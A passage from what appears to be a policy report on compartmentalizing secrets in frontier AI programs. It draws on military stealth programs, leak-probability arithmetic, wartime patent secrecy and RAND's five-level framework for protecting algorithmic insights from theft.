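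Secrecy probably did more to hide the trouble. People on the program abandoned standard reporting procedures, passed information by word of mouth, and kept officials assigned to Cheney and the Navy secretary away. When government cost analysts visited the Fort Worth plant in January 1990, they had to leave their notes with the contractor for a security review. One set went missing, and the contractor later decided it had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General questioned any procedure that gives a contractor control over the notes of the people checking its work.

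Christle's experience is the best evidence against the access list. If he needed only a day or two with the reports, an outsider with earlier access would probably have raised the alarm sooner. Contractors were spending $120 million to $150 million a month by the end of 1990, so even a few months' notice would have been valuable. But the two warnings from 1989 had led to no action, and several people with full access preferred the more optimistic numbers. Betti might have overruled any additional readers too. Still, the access rules had kept Christle from learning about the A-12 earlier, and Betti then held his inexperience with the program against him.

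The contractors later argued in court that secrecy had also damaged the design, because the government had withheld stealth knowledge gained on two other secret aircraft, the B-2 bomber and the F-117. No court could resolve this claim without exposing those secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they were, so the government couldn't reclaim $1.35 billion in payments and the companies couldn't collect $1.2 billion in damages. They settled in 2014, with the companies providing about $400 million in aircraft and credits.

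### Why the F-117 succeeded

The F-117 was also a secret stealth plane, and the Air Force hid its existence until November 1988, about five years after it became operational. Lockheed won the development contract in November 1978, flew the first aircraft in June 1981, and delivered 59 production planes. A program can evidently be very secret and still work, so the A-12's failure needs some other explanation.

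Part of the explanation is that Lockheed had less left to discover. It had already flown small demonstrators, code-named Have Blue, whose flat, angled surfaces scattered radar, so the Air Force knew the central idea worked before it ordered the full-sized F-117. The A-12 never had a flying demonstrator. Lockheed also borrowed engines and flight-control parts from existing fighters. Both demonstrators and the first production F-117 crashed, but the program didn't depend on solving every hard problem at once under a fixed price.

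Lockheed also designed the F-117 in a single small division, the Skunk Works, where engineers could get the results they needed from each other and did not have to rely on a rival for half of the plane. This makes the F-117 a weak precedent for spreading an AI model's development among many performers, because the program kept its secret from outsiders while one company held the complete design.

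### Undoing compartments

The Pentagon has been trying to loosen this system. In July 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued guidance on reforming special access programs (SAPs), and around the end of that year she approved a new classification policy for space programs, which replaced one about twenty years old. Many of the military's space systems were in SAPs, so the commanders who might need them, and the allies who might fight alongside those commanders, often couldn't learn what the systems did. The new policy let the services move programs down to ordinary secret or top secret handling, but it did not make them public.

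According to a December 2024 statement, no weapon system had yet completed the process. The Department of Defense instruction suggests why ending special protection takes so long. Before closing a program, officials have to deal with its contracts, computer systems and classified material, and work out the effects on other SAPs and on cooperation with allies.

Since that statement, the Department of Defense manual of January 2025 has made it easier to join SAPs meant for wide use across the armed forces. Someone who already has access to one of these programs can't be found ineligible for another of the same type and sensitivity, provided they have a real need to know and no troubling information has emerged. Access to another program doesn't count as a qualification for the most restricted ones. The change helps more people get into a compartment, but the information stays in special access.

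The 9/11 Commission made a broad case against excessive compartments in its 2004 report. In early 2000 the CIA knew that a suspected al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa. It did not put him on a watch list until August 2001, when he was already in the United States, and the FBI failed to find him before he helped hijack a plane on September 11. The commission found that agencies punished people for disclosing too much but gave them little reward for sharing. It also criticized the need-to-know rule for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information.

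Poor follow-up and confusion about legal limits, rather than formal compartments, caused some of that failure. The criticism of need to know is stronger than the example used to support it, and it applies even more to research than to intelligence. Nobody can reliably predict which failed experiment will give a researcher on another team the missing idea, whereas a supervisor can usually tell which drawings a machinist needs for a job.

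### What would carry over to AI

A secret AI program could adopt access lists almost unchanged. It could also use cleared facilities, and RAND's security recommendations for AI companies already draw on the standards for intelligence facilities. The contractor rules would also be useful. A data supplier could work from a security form that covered only its own dataset, and it would need permission before using what it learned in its commercial products. The requirement to return material at the end of a contract would be harder to enforce for a model than for a numbered document, because a company could delete one copy of the weights and keep another.

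The Pentagon can add new information to an existing special access program without creating another one, so an AI program could set up broad compartments in advance for data, training methods and evaluation. Researchers then wouldn't have to wait 210 days for approval each time they had an idea, which matters because an AI team may try many ideas in that time. The drawback is that each compartment would hold a great deal of information, as Los Alamos did.

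Staffing would be more difficult. The SAP rules work best when managers know who will do which job for years. Under the Department of Defense manual, employees who are away for more than 180 days normally lose access, and contractors keep their access in a new position only if they stay on the same contract. Nominees must be US citizens, except for foreign nationals admitted under separate agreements. This requirement would rule out many of the people who now build frontier models. AI researchers also move between projects as results come in. Because the number of places is fixed, a manager who unexpectedly needed a specialist might have to remove someone or ask for a larger quota.

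Judging by the A-12, a frontier program should also put a few independent evaluators on the access list from the first day and let them read the raw results and keep their own notes. They should report to someone whose career doesn't depend on the program's success. Christle had the skill to find the overrun, but he got the reports only a month before Cheney told Congress that the program was fine.

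## What dividing a secret protects and what it costs in research speed

Dividing a secret into compartments limits how much any one leak reveals, but it also slows research because each researcher knows less. Simple arithmetic shows how large the protection can be and what weakens it. The slowdown is harder to measure, though economists have found a few ways to estimate it.

### The arithmetic of leaks

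Suppose n people know a secret, and each has a probability q of leaking it within a year. They might sell it, take it to a new employer or leave a laptop on a train. If they act independently, nobody leaks with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the secret is divided into k parts and each part goes to a separate group of n people, an adversary who needs every part gets the whole secret only if all k groups leak. This happens with probability Pᵏ.

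Suppose each of 200 researchers has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year. If they all know the whole secret, there is a 63% chance that it gets out. If they work in four groups of 50, each knowing a different part, each group has a 22% chance of leaking, and the chance that all four leak is 0.24%. The chance that some part gets out is still 63%, because the same 200 people can leak something.

Google has done little to compartmentalize information about its products. According to *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), its staff could read about nearly every upcoming product on the company's internal network. In 2017 Waymo, Google's former self-driving division, alleged that one engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had taken more than 14,000 documents a few weeks before he left to start his own company.

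Someone also has to know how the parts fit together. Adding ten managers who know everything would raise the risk that the whole secret leaks from 0.24% to about 5%. Removing one of those managers would cut the risk by about half a percentage point, twice as much as making all four compartments leakproof.

The protection also weakens over time, because a part that has leaked stays leaked. Over five years, even without the managers, the chance that all four groups have leaked grows from 0.24% to 26%. That is still far lower than the 99% chance that an undivided secret would have leaked by then.

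### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but often they are not. Four compartments may share a file server, an email system or an administrator with every password. If a shared weakness exposes everything with probability 5% a year, the annual risk that the whole secret leaks is about 5.2%, and dividing the researchers into forty groups would not bring it below 5%. Separate networks and separate administrators would then reduce the risk more than extra compartments.

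People's loyalties can be correlated too. Baldwin and Henkel (2015), in *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection*, use the word "clan" for people who stay loyal or defect together, such as a team that has moved together from one employer to another. If the 200 researchers form 50 clans of four, with one member in each compartment, a single disloyal clan can leak the whole secret. If each clan leaks with the same 0.5% probability as an individual did before, the probability of that happening is 22%. If the researchers instead form 40 clans of five, each working inside one compartment, the probability falls below one in 100,000. Scattering old friends across a program therefore partly undoes the compartments.

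The formula also assumes that a thief needs every part. Baldwin and Henkel use a number β, between 0 and 1, for how much the parts depend on each other. At β = 1 the parts are worthless except as a complete set, and at β = 0 each part keeps its full share of the value. Their formula for what defectors gain implies that, with equal parts, the expected share of the secret's value to leak is

(1 − β)·P + β·Pᵏ

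For the four groups of 50, this comes to 0.24% at β = 1, 11% at β = 0.5 and 22% at β = 0. Even 22% is much lower than 63%, because each leaker can give away only a quarter of the secret. A frontier AI project has parts at both ends of the scale. Almost any developer could use a well-cleaned dataset or a faster training method, while the settings for one particular cluster would be of little use elsewhere.

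An adversary may also be able to reinvent what it fails to steal. If its own researchers can work out any one of the four parts from the other three, the risk rises from 0.24% to 3.6%. If they can work out any two, it rises to 21%, about the same as the risk of losing a single compartment. Adding parts therefore improves protection only if those parts are hard to reinvent.

The formula also fails for the weights of a trained model, but for a different reason: one file contains the result of all the parts. If ten people can copy that file, the risk is about 5% no matter how finely the program has divided the recipe. Compartments are better suited to algorithmic insights, which, as RAND notes, a developer can't gather on secured servers as it can with weights.

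### When a firm gains by dividing what it knows

In the eighteenth century, Augustus, the ruler of Saxony, kept his monopoly on European porcelain by imprisoning its inventor in a fortress. Baldwin and Henkel recount that when the inventor was close to death, Augustus ordered him to teach the paste recipe to one successor and the glaze recipe to another. Neither man could then leave Saxony and set up a complete factory. The split probably did little to hinder the work, since a person can make good glaze without knowing how to make the paste.

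Dividing a secret usually slows research. Rønde (2001), in *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing*, modeled a firm whose competitors may hire its employees to get its secrets. Sharing information makes the firm more efficient but gives departing employees more to take with them. If the law protects trade secrets weakly, the firm may do better by restricting what employees know, even if this makes it less efficient. Restricting information helps most when it reduces efficiency only slightly and competition is neither very tough nor very weak. Presumably a rival would profit little from the secret if competition were very tough, and a leak would do the firm little harm if it had hardly any competition.

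Rønde also found that a firm profits more by giving employees different information than by giving some employees more than others. The worked example with ten managers illustrates a possible reason, which is that tiered access leaves most of the risk with the few people at the top who know everything.

Baldwin and Henkel give the firm three choices. It can trust its N employees, license the secret to a competitor from the start, or pay every employee enough to stay loyal. Let V be what the secret is worth to a monopolist, αV what it is worth to each of two competitors, and t the probability that an employee is trustworthy, which corresponds to 1 − q above. The choices are then worth:

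- Trust: [tᴺ + α(1 − tᴺ)]·V
- License: 2α·V
- Pay: (1 − αN)·V

Dividing the work into M modules replaces N with N/M, even if every module is valuable alone. With 200 employees, t = 99.5% and α = 0.3, trusting everyone is worth 0.56V and licensing is worth 0.60V, so without modules the firm should license the secret rather than try to keep it. With four modules, trusting everyone is worth 0.84V, so the firm should divide the secret as long as the lost efficiency is worth less than about 24% of V. If the parts are worthless separately, it could accept a loss of almost 40%. Paying for loyalty isn't feasible at this size, since each employee would need a bonus worth 0.3V.

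These thresholds look generous, but Baldwin and Henkel treat the cost of dividing as a fixed sum, which suits a factory better than a laboratory. They cite Michelin, which had a monopoly on making high-quality steel-belted radial tires in the 1960s. The company separated belt making from tire making and did not rotate employees between them, so only a few very senior managers knew the whole process. But Baldwin and Henkel assume that everyone needs unrestricted access in a system where every design decision affects every other. Preparing data for a frontier model can probably be separated as belt making was, while work on training algorithms is closer to a system that can't be divided, because the techniques interact.

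IBM's System/360 computer shows how dividing a product into modules can make its secrets harder to protect. IBM sold disk drives, tape drives and printers that customers could plug in separately. An engineer who left with the know-how for one device could sell a competing version to IBM's own customers, and many did. Michelin, by contrast, did not sell its steel belts separately. A program that relies on compartments to protect its secrets has to keep outsiders from attaching their own parts, even though users may greatly value that convenience.

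### What researchers lose

Two groups that can't read each other's notes may run the same failed experiment. Making up the lost time takes more people, which makes leaks more likely. If each of the four compartments grew from 50 researchers to 60, the risk of the whole secret leaking would roughly double, to 0.46%.

Missed combinations of facts are probably a larger loss. Among 200 people there are 19,900 pairs who might compare notes, but dividing them into four closed groups of 50 leaves only 4,900. If an idea depends on three facts scattered at random among the four groups, all three land in the same group only about one time in sixteen. Sensible boundaries do better than random ones because they keep related facts together, at least when somebody already knows the facts are related.

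Psychologists study a similar problem in hidden-profile experiments, which *Consilience* (2026) describes. Each group member receives shared facts that favor a mediocre choice and private facts that, combined with the other members' private facts, reveal the best one. A meta-analysis of 65 such studies found that these groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The participants were free to tell each other everything, but they spent much more time discussing what they all already knew. Psychologists design these problems so that the shared facts mislead, so the eightfold figure doesn't estimate the effect in ordinary research. But it suggests that a weekly meeting between compartments would bring together less of the divided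 information than its organizers expect.

Errors last longer when the person who would recognize them isn't allowed to see them. *Knowledge protection in firms* draws on interviews at HP Labs, the research arm of Hewlett-Packard, where one security specialist described breaking the rules to warn colleagues who were about to make a serious mistake, beginning with "I am telling you something I really shouldn't tell you". With outside organizations, the specialist said, some information had to stay secret no matter how badly the silence hurt them. This is worrying for an AI program with many performers, because its compartments would separate organizations, and people seem least willing to bend the rules for outsiders. Groves provided an official way around such restrictions by letting anyone telephone him about a possible delay.

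In the HP Labs interviews, staff talked about delays more often than about the worse decisions and reduced creativity that the interviewers had expected to hear restrictions caused. On one software project, engineers put identifying tags into every copy of the source code so that the company could trace a leak. The tags worked, but they delayed distribution and made the project take longer. Five interviews at one site are too few to establish how common such delays are. Staff can also notice and report a delay more easily than an idea they never had because they lacked the necessary information.

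Compartments also slow the movement of staff. A lab that did as Michelin did would lose one of the main ways good methods spread between teams. If it let people move, some employees would gradually come to know several parts of the secret. One researcher who had worked in all four compartments of the example would know the whole secret and would alone triple the risk to it.

### Measuring the loss in wartime patents

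US patent records can be used to measure how secrecy affects invention, whereas Szilard's claim that compartments delayed the atomic bomb by eighteen months was a guess. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the more than 11,000 patent applications that the US Patent Office ordered into secrecy during the Second World War, under a power Congress granted in July 1940. Inventors who received an order could not disclose the invention, obtain the patent or appeal, and eventually risked two years in prison if they talked. About one application in 25 became secret during the war, but for radar the share reached 61% in the peak year.

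Officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. The secret patents went on to receive more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. Gross therefore compared secret patents with open ones in the same technical class and filing year, and checked whether the gap depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. That length varied because the Patent Office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, on November 30, 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

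Secrecy reduced follow-on invention for firms outside the government's wartime research program. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable open ones to be cited even once. For patents filed in 1945, the difference shifted about 13 points in favor of the secret ones, which put them ahead. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years later, and the gap faded after that. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, though other inventors eventually picked up the ideas.

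He found no such effect for firms inside the research program, or for all firms combined. The contractors in the program could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. They also had the government as a customer, so sharing may not explain the difference. If it does, a divided AI program could avoid much of the damage by granting exceptions quickly.

Secrecy also affected what firms sold and what they worked on next. Gross searched DuPont's catalogs for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. His estimates also imply that a firm with secrecy orders on all its wartime applications in a field was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than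 a firm with hardly any, and the effect persisted through 1960.

In return, the government seems to have got the secrecy it wanted. Technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents did not become relatively more common in other patents and in books until 1945.

Gross's study bears on compartments only indirectly. He measured secrecy between firms and left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government kept those secret after the war. Firms under secrecy orders also lost the right to profit from their inventions, which probably drove some of them out of the affected fields, whereas a government program would pay its performers even if their work stayed secret. The loss of follow-on inventions is more relevant, because a compartment withholds information from other inventors much as a secrecy order did. Citations measure that loss imperfectly because patent examiners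 added most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions were related but not that one inventor had read about the other's work.

*Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms* (Andreicovici, Bormann and Hombach, 2025) gives some indirect support from ordinary companies. It studies how companies changed as US states adopted a stronger trade-secret law at different times. Once the law protected them better, companies connected more of their sites to a shared management system, and their internal information and decisions improved. Fear of leaks had apparently been keeping useful information from people who needed it.

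### Thin evidence from AI research

There is little evidence on how compartments affect AI labs, and experts disagree about how much productivity the labs would lose. The closest experiments use AI agents in place of researchers. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 kinds of computing task, such as sorting a list or finding its largest number. Each agent received an equal share of the data and could communicate freely with the others. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, teams of two had success rates 15–49% lower than a single agent with all the data. For teams of 50, success rates on the harder tasks were 80–100% lower than the single agent's.

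Lack of information explains only part of this. On the easiest tasks, the best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 88% for partial correctness but got the full answer only 62% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents often had the facts they needed but failed to put them together. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports a similar weakness in 15 language models on hidden-profile problems, which discussion reduced but did not eliminate.

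These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and newer models may be much better at combining information from other agents. Finding the largest number in a list is also very different from designing a training method. Still, the agents failed even when they could communicate without limits, and real compartments would forbid much of that communication.

### How long the secret has to last

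The more time rivals would need to discover a secret for themselves, the more delay it is worth accepting to protect it. Suppose they would need L years, and leaks of the undivided secret occur at a steady rate of h a year. A leak at time t then costs the remaining L − t years of the lead, and the average loss is

L − (1 − e^(−hL))/h

For 200 people who each have a 0.5% chance of leaking per year, h is almost exactly one. The table compares the average loss with and without the four compartments, leaving out managers and shared weaknesses.

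| Time until rivals catch up | Average lead lost, undivided | Average lead lost, four compartments | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 months | almost none | 0.3 months |
| 6 months | 1.3 months | almost none | 1.3 months |
| 1 year | 4.4 months | almost none | 4.4 months |
| 4 years | 36 months | 2 months | 34 months |

A lead eight times as long justifies about 26 times as much delay, because a short-lived secret will probably become obsolete before anyone leaks it, and a leak would leave little of the lead to lose. The numbers depend on the invented leak rate, but the pattern holds for any steady rate low enough that leaks are fairly rare over the shorter period.

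*Knowledge protection in firms* points to the same conflict in ordinary business. In a 1994 survey of 1,478 US industrial laboratories, secrecy and being first to market were the protections that firms emphasized most, but the HP Labs interviews suggest that a firm may have to trade one for the other. An AI lab whose rivals will find its latest training trick within six months shouldn't accept a delay of more than five or six weeks to protect it. The lab would do better to share such tricks freely among its own staff and compartmentalize only the few ideas that would take rivals years to find, although it would have to guess in advance which ideas those are.

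## Compartments for research knowledge inside an AI company

Much of what a thief could steal from a frontier AI company is now algorithmic insight. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although he called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The same day, December 4, his co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, much of what separates Anthropic from a rival with the same chips is know-how,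 which is far easier to steal than computing hardware.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, cites estimates that better algorithms roughly tripled the value of a given amount of computing power each year from 2012 to 2023. Developers also increased the computing power behind frontier models about fivefold a year. Measured in doublings, algorithms supplied about two-fifths of the combined growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the algorithmic gain at about sixfold a year, which would raise that share to slightly over half if computing power kept growing at the same pace. At sixfold a year, two years of algorithmic secrets would be worth as much as a cluster 36 times as large, compared with about ten times at Aschenbrenner's rate.

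Training with less computing power also weakens the case for publishing insights and controlling chips instead. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, points to Plan A, a proposal that would make algorithmic progress public because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models need less computing power than most people assumed, clusters too small to monitor could soon be dangerous. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing power.

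How much a stolen insight helps a thief depends on the thief's computing power, because many techniques help little, or even hurt, in small training runs and become useful only in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of a network for each token. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A thief with a small cluster could test the idea, see almost no benefit and discard it. Thieves with plenty of chips gain the most, and they are also likely to have the most money to spend on stealing.

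### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's framework for protecting model weights. They held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty experts, half of whom contributed remotely, and interviewed eight experts separately. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well various defenses would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of scores to see where defenses were too weak or stronger than necessary. They arrived at five security levels, each designed to stop one class of attacker.

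| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Informal need to know |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Named compartments, enforced by software |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Separate encryption keys |
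| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The insiders at level 3 usually have far less money than the table suggests, but their existing access makes up for it.

The report lists 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories. Attackers can run malicious code, steal passwords, break the access controls or find a way around them. They can also exploit AI systems, recruit or manipulate people, spy on rooms and networks, get at the hardware, or compromise a supplier. Thirty-eight of the methods come from RAND's work on weights. Most of the six new ones work because an insight is small enough for a person to see, overhear or remember. They include reading a researcher's screen from behind, drawing secrets out in friendly conversation,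 and approaching former employees. Someone could also read a whiteboard diagram through a window. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a chip bag, that vibrated as people talked.

The experts worried most about spies who work through people. They also thought amateurs could use several methods, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and indiscreet former employees. A company can't count on blocking all 44 routes, so it also has to limit how much an attacker gets from any one of them. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central organizing principle for protecting insights. They let each company decide where to draw the boundaries. A company might separate architecture design from training data processing, or current capabilities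 from future plans.

### One question at five levels

The report illustrates the levels with Dr. Chen, a researcher at an imaginary frontier company. One team there has developed a training recipe that uses much less computing power than competitors' methods. Chen works on another team, which chooses training data, and she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

If the company takes no precautions, she asks a colleague on Slack. He pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she saves it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into her laptop or a channel member's account gets the complete recipe.

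At level 1, the company encrypts its communications, keeps its documents in central repositories and requires more than a password to log in. But every employee can still open every repository, so Chen reads the full recipe there. An attacker who takes over any employee's account can do the same.

At Level 2, the company has an informal need-to-know rule. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The head sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An attacker who compromises Chen gets this summary and her own team's material, but not the recipe. The protection depends on managers' judgment, and a helpful colleague could still send her too much.

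At level 3 the compartments get codewords, ALPINE for the training recipe and SUMMIT for the data work. Employees sign a separate secrecy agreement for each compartment, and software enforces the access lists. A researcher with access to ALPINE writes a sanitized summary, which reaches Chen through a logged channel. The transfer sets off an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An attacker who controls all of SUMMIT's systems still gets only the summary from ALPINE. An insider who asks for material from one compartment after another leaves a record. The company also bans personal devices and removable storage for research and monitors employees' computer use for unusual behavior.

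At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker with full control of every SUMMIT server can't unlock anything in ALPINE. Two people in ALPINE have to approve Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden marker that identifies her as the recipient, so the company can trace the summary to her copy if it turns up at a competitor. If she quotes from it in a document of her own, the operating system tags that document too and restricts where she can send it. Employees accept rules on foreign travel, have to report certain relationships, and need approval for publications. They also take mandatory vacations, partly so that irregularities come to light while they are away.

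At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question through administrators who handle requests but aren't allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer inside their own building, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device that the company then wipes. Nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and anyone who transfers between them may have to wait out a cooling-off period. Each compartment also buys its equipment through separate channels. An attacker who has compromised all of SUMMIT has to begin a new operation to get into ALPINE. Leaks from the two compartments are therefore close to independent, as the arithmetic of dividing a secret assumes, though the company's executives may still know what is in both.

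### Costs and disagreements

From level 2 upward, Chen always receives a summary. At higher levels, the summary takes longer to get and it is harder for an attacker to reach anything else. A competitor could still learn from the summary alone that the right data mix improves this kind of training, and roughly which mixes to try.

The example is also favorable to compartments, because a summary is enough to answer her question. In practice, she might want to test several data mixes with the actual recipe. The ALPINE team would then have to run those tests for her, or she would have to send each follow-up question through the same approvals. Whoever writes the summary also has to guess which details matter for data they may not be allowed to see.

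Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ban on belonging to two top compartments particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. They advise companies to organize the work so that few people need to do so, but training methods may be as hard to divide as bomb design was at Los Alamos.

Even a company that accepts these drawbacks may be unable to isolate its insights completely. From level 2 onward, RAND's framework for weights requires a company to keep them only on servers, which eliminates a whole class of attacks on laptops. A company can't similarly confine an idea that its researchers use every day. The report calls complete isolation extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. It also makes a more tentative claim about level 5 than about the other levels, describing it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to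 stop most top-priority state operations.

The experts agreed on the importance of compartments and personnel security but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most experts with intelligence backgrounds considered these essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Measures that would noticeably slow research were even more controversial. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that the disruption would be serious, but they differed over whether the insights were valuable enough to justify that disruption.

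Answering that question requires knowing how frontier research gets done, but only one of the twenty workshop participants had expertise in AI research, and most of the others specialized in security. The panel was therefore much better qualified to judge how an insight might be stolen than how many discoveries a company would lose by protecting it.

Companies also have to decide early, because building and accrediting the facilities for level 5 can take years. They may need the government's help with this and with vetting the staff. By the time the facilities are ready, a company's present insights may be obsolete, so it would be betting on the value of insights it doesn't have yet.

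### What companies do

The available accounts suggest that company practice falls between levels 2 and 3. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted information about sensitive projects to selected staff, a practice known inside the company as "tenting". While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, under the code name Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing the model in shared parts of the office. Codewords and access lists belong to level 3, but a rule that depends on employees checking with each other is closer to level 2.

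Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a similar approach earlier, in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the company compartmentalized its "compute multipliers", meaning techniques that get more out of the same computing power. Kaplan and McCandlish now credit these insights with much of the recent progress. Amodei's statement was too general to show how many people were in each compartment or what stopped them from sharing information across compartments.

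More recent evidence shows how closely Anthropic guards such knowledge from outsiders. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence but redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The report quotes the company's explanation that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are evidence of secrecy toward competitors, not of compartments among Anthropic's own staff, since a company could redact a report heavily while letting every employee read the original.

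The company itself can still hold the complete capability under any of these arrangements. A government program could put the same boundaries between separate performers, but Chen's question would then have to pass between organizations that might be competitors and would have less reason to answer it well.

### How insights get out anyway

Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Former employees may still have to keep secrets, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an employee may not realize that something they know is a secret. The knowledge may seem like ordinary experience, such as a sense of which ideas aren't worth trying. Level 3 helps somewhat, because its secrecy agreements name each compartment and its rules.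 Compartments also limit what any one person can take, but a competitor that hires one researcher from each may be able to assemble the whole recipe.

In February 2025, the US Justice Department announced further charges against a Chinese national who had worked for a large American technology company. Prosecutors accused him of uploading its confidential technical information before leaving to start his own company. Logging and limits on copying are well suited to catching someone who takes files, but they can't stop a departing researcher from using what they remember.

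Companies have also published some of their most valuable insights. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use this technique to show how valuable a theft could have been. A company that had stolen it before publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on, though it would not have gained a finished model. Once the paper was published, every competitor could use the technique without stealing it. Level 4 therefore requires a company to review its employees' publications, which may drive away researchers who care about their scientific reputations.

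A competitor can also learn a lot from the product. The RAND report notes that outsiders may see no trace of a subtle training trick, but can easily notice and reproduce the idea of a reasoning model. OpenAI, for example, kept o1 inside its tent until it released a preview in September 2024, and even then it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with a paper explaining how it had trained R1 using reinforcement learning. The tent may have protected OpenAI's lead during development, but the lead lasted only about four months after the release.

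Reproducing such a result still takes resources. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the base model for R1. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A competitor without comparable chips and engineers could not have built o1 even after reading every OpenAI document about it.

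Competitors who follow can also move faster than the leader. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) suggests that the computing power needed to match an existing capability may fall as much as sixtyfold a year. Estimates for several levels of capability in the post's discussion were lower, at 16- to 26-fold. One participant found those plausible as a measure of the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, but thought they overstated true catch-up progress. Even the lower figures are well above the three- to sixfold gains estimated for algorithms generally. Some of the difference probably comes from distillation and published methods, which compartments inside the leading company can't prevent. Followers also benefit from knowing that the result is possible.

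Leading AI companies had long treated pretraining loss curves as some of their most sensitive secrets because the curves reflect the quality of a company's data, architecture and algorithms, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI published its curve on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The curves show what is possible but don't contain the methods, so the companies can still keep the methods in compartments.

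McCandlish's disclosure may be more useful to a competitor than a loss curve. He acknowledged that revealing Anthropic's training figures hurt the company competitively. A competitor that has been using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a comparable model now knows that a method requiring fewer exists, and it can tell its researchers to look for it.

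## Splitting training data and model modules among performers

A government program could have separate performers each train part of a model on data the others never see, instead of relying on compartments inside one company. Researchers have built several schemes like this, mostly so that hospitals, publishers and other owners of private data can contribute to a model without handing the data over. Protecting data doesn't necessarily prevent one performer from holding a complete capability, so it matters who ends up with a complete working model under each scheme.

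### Routers and experts

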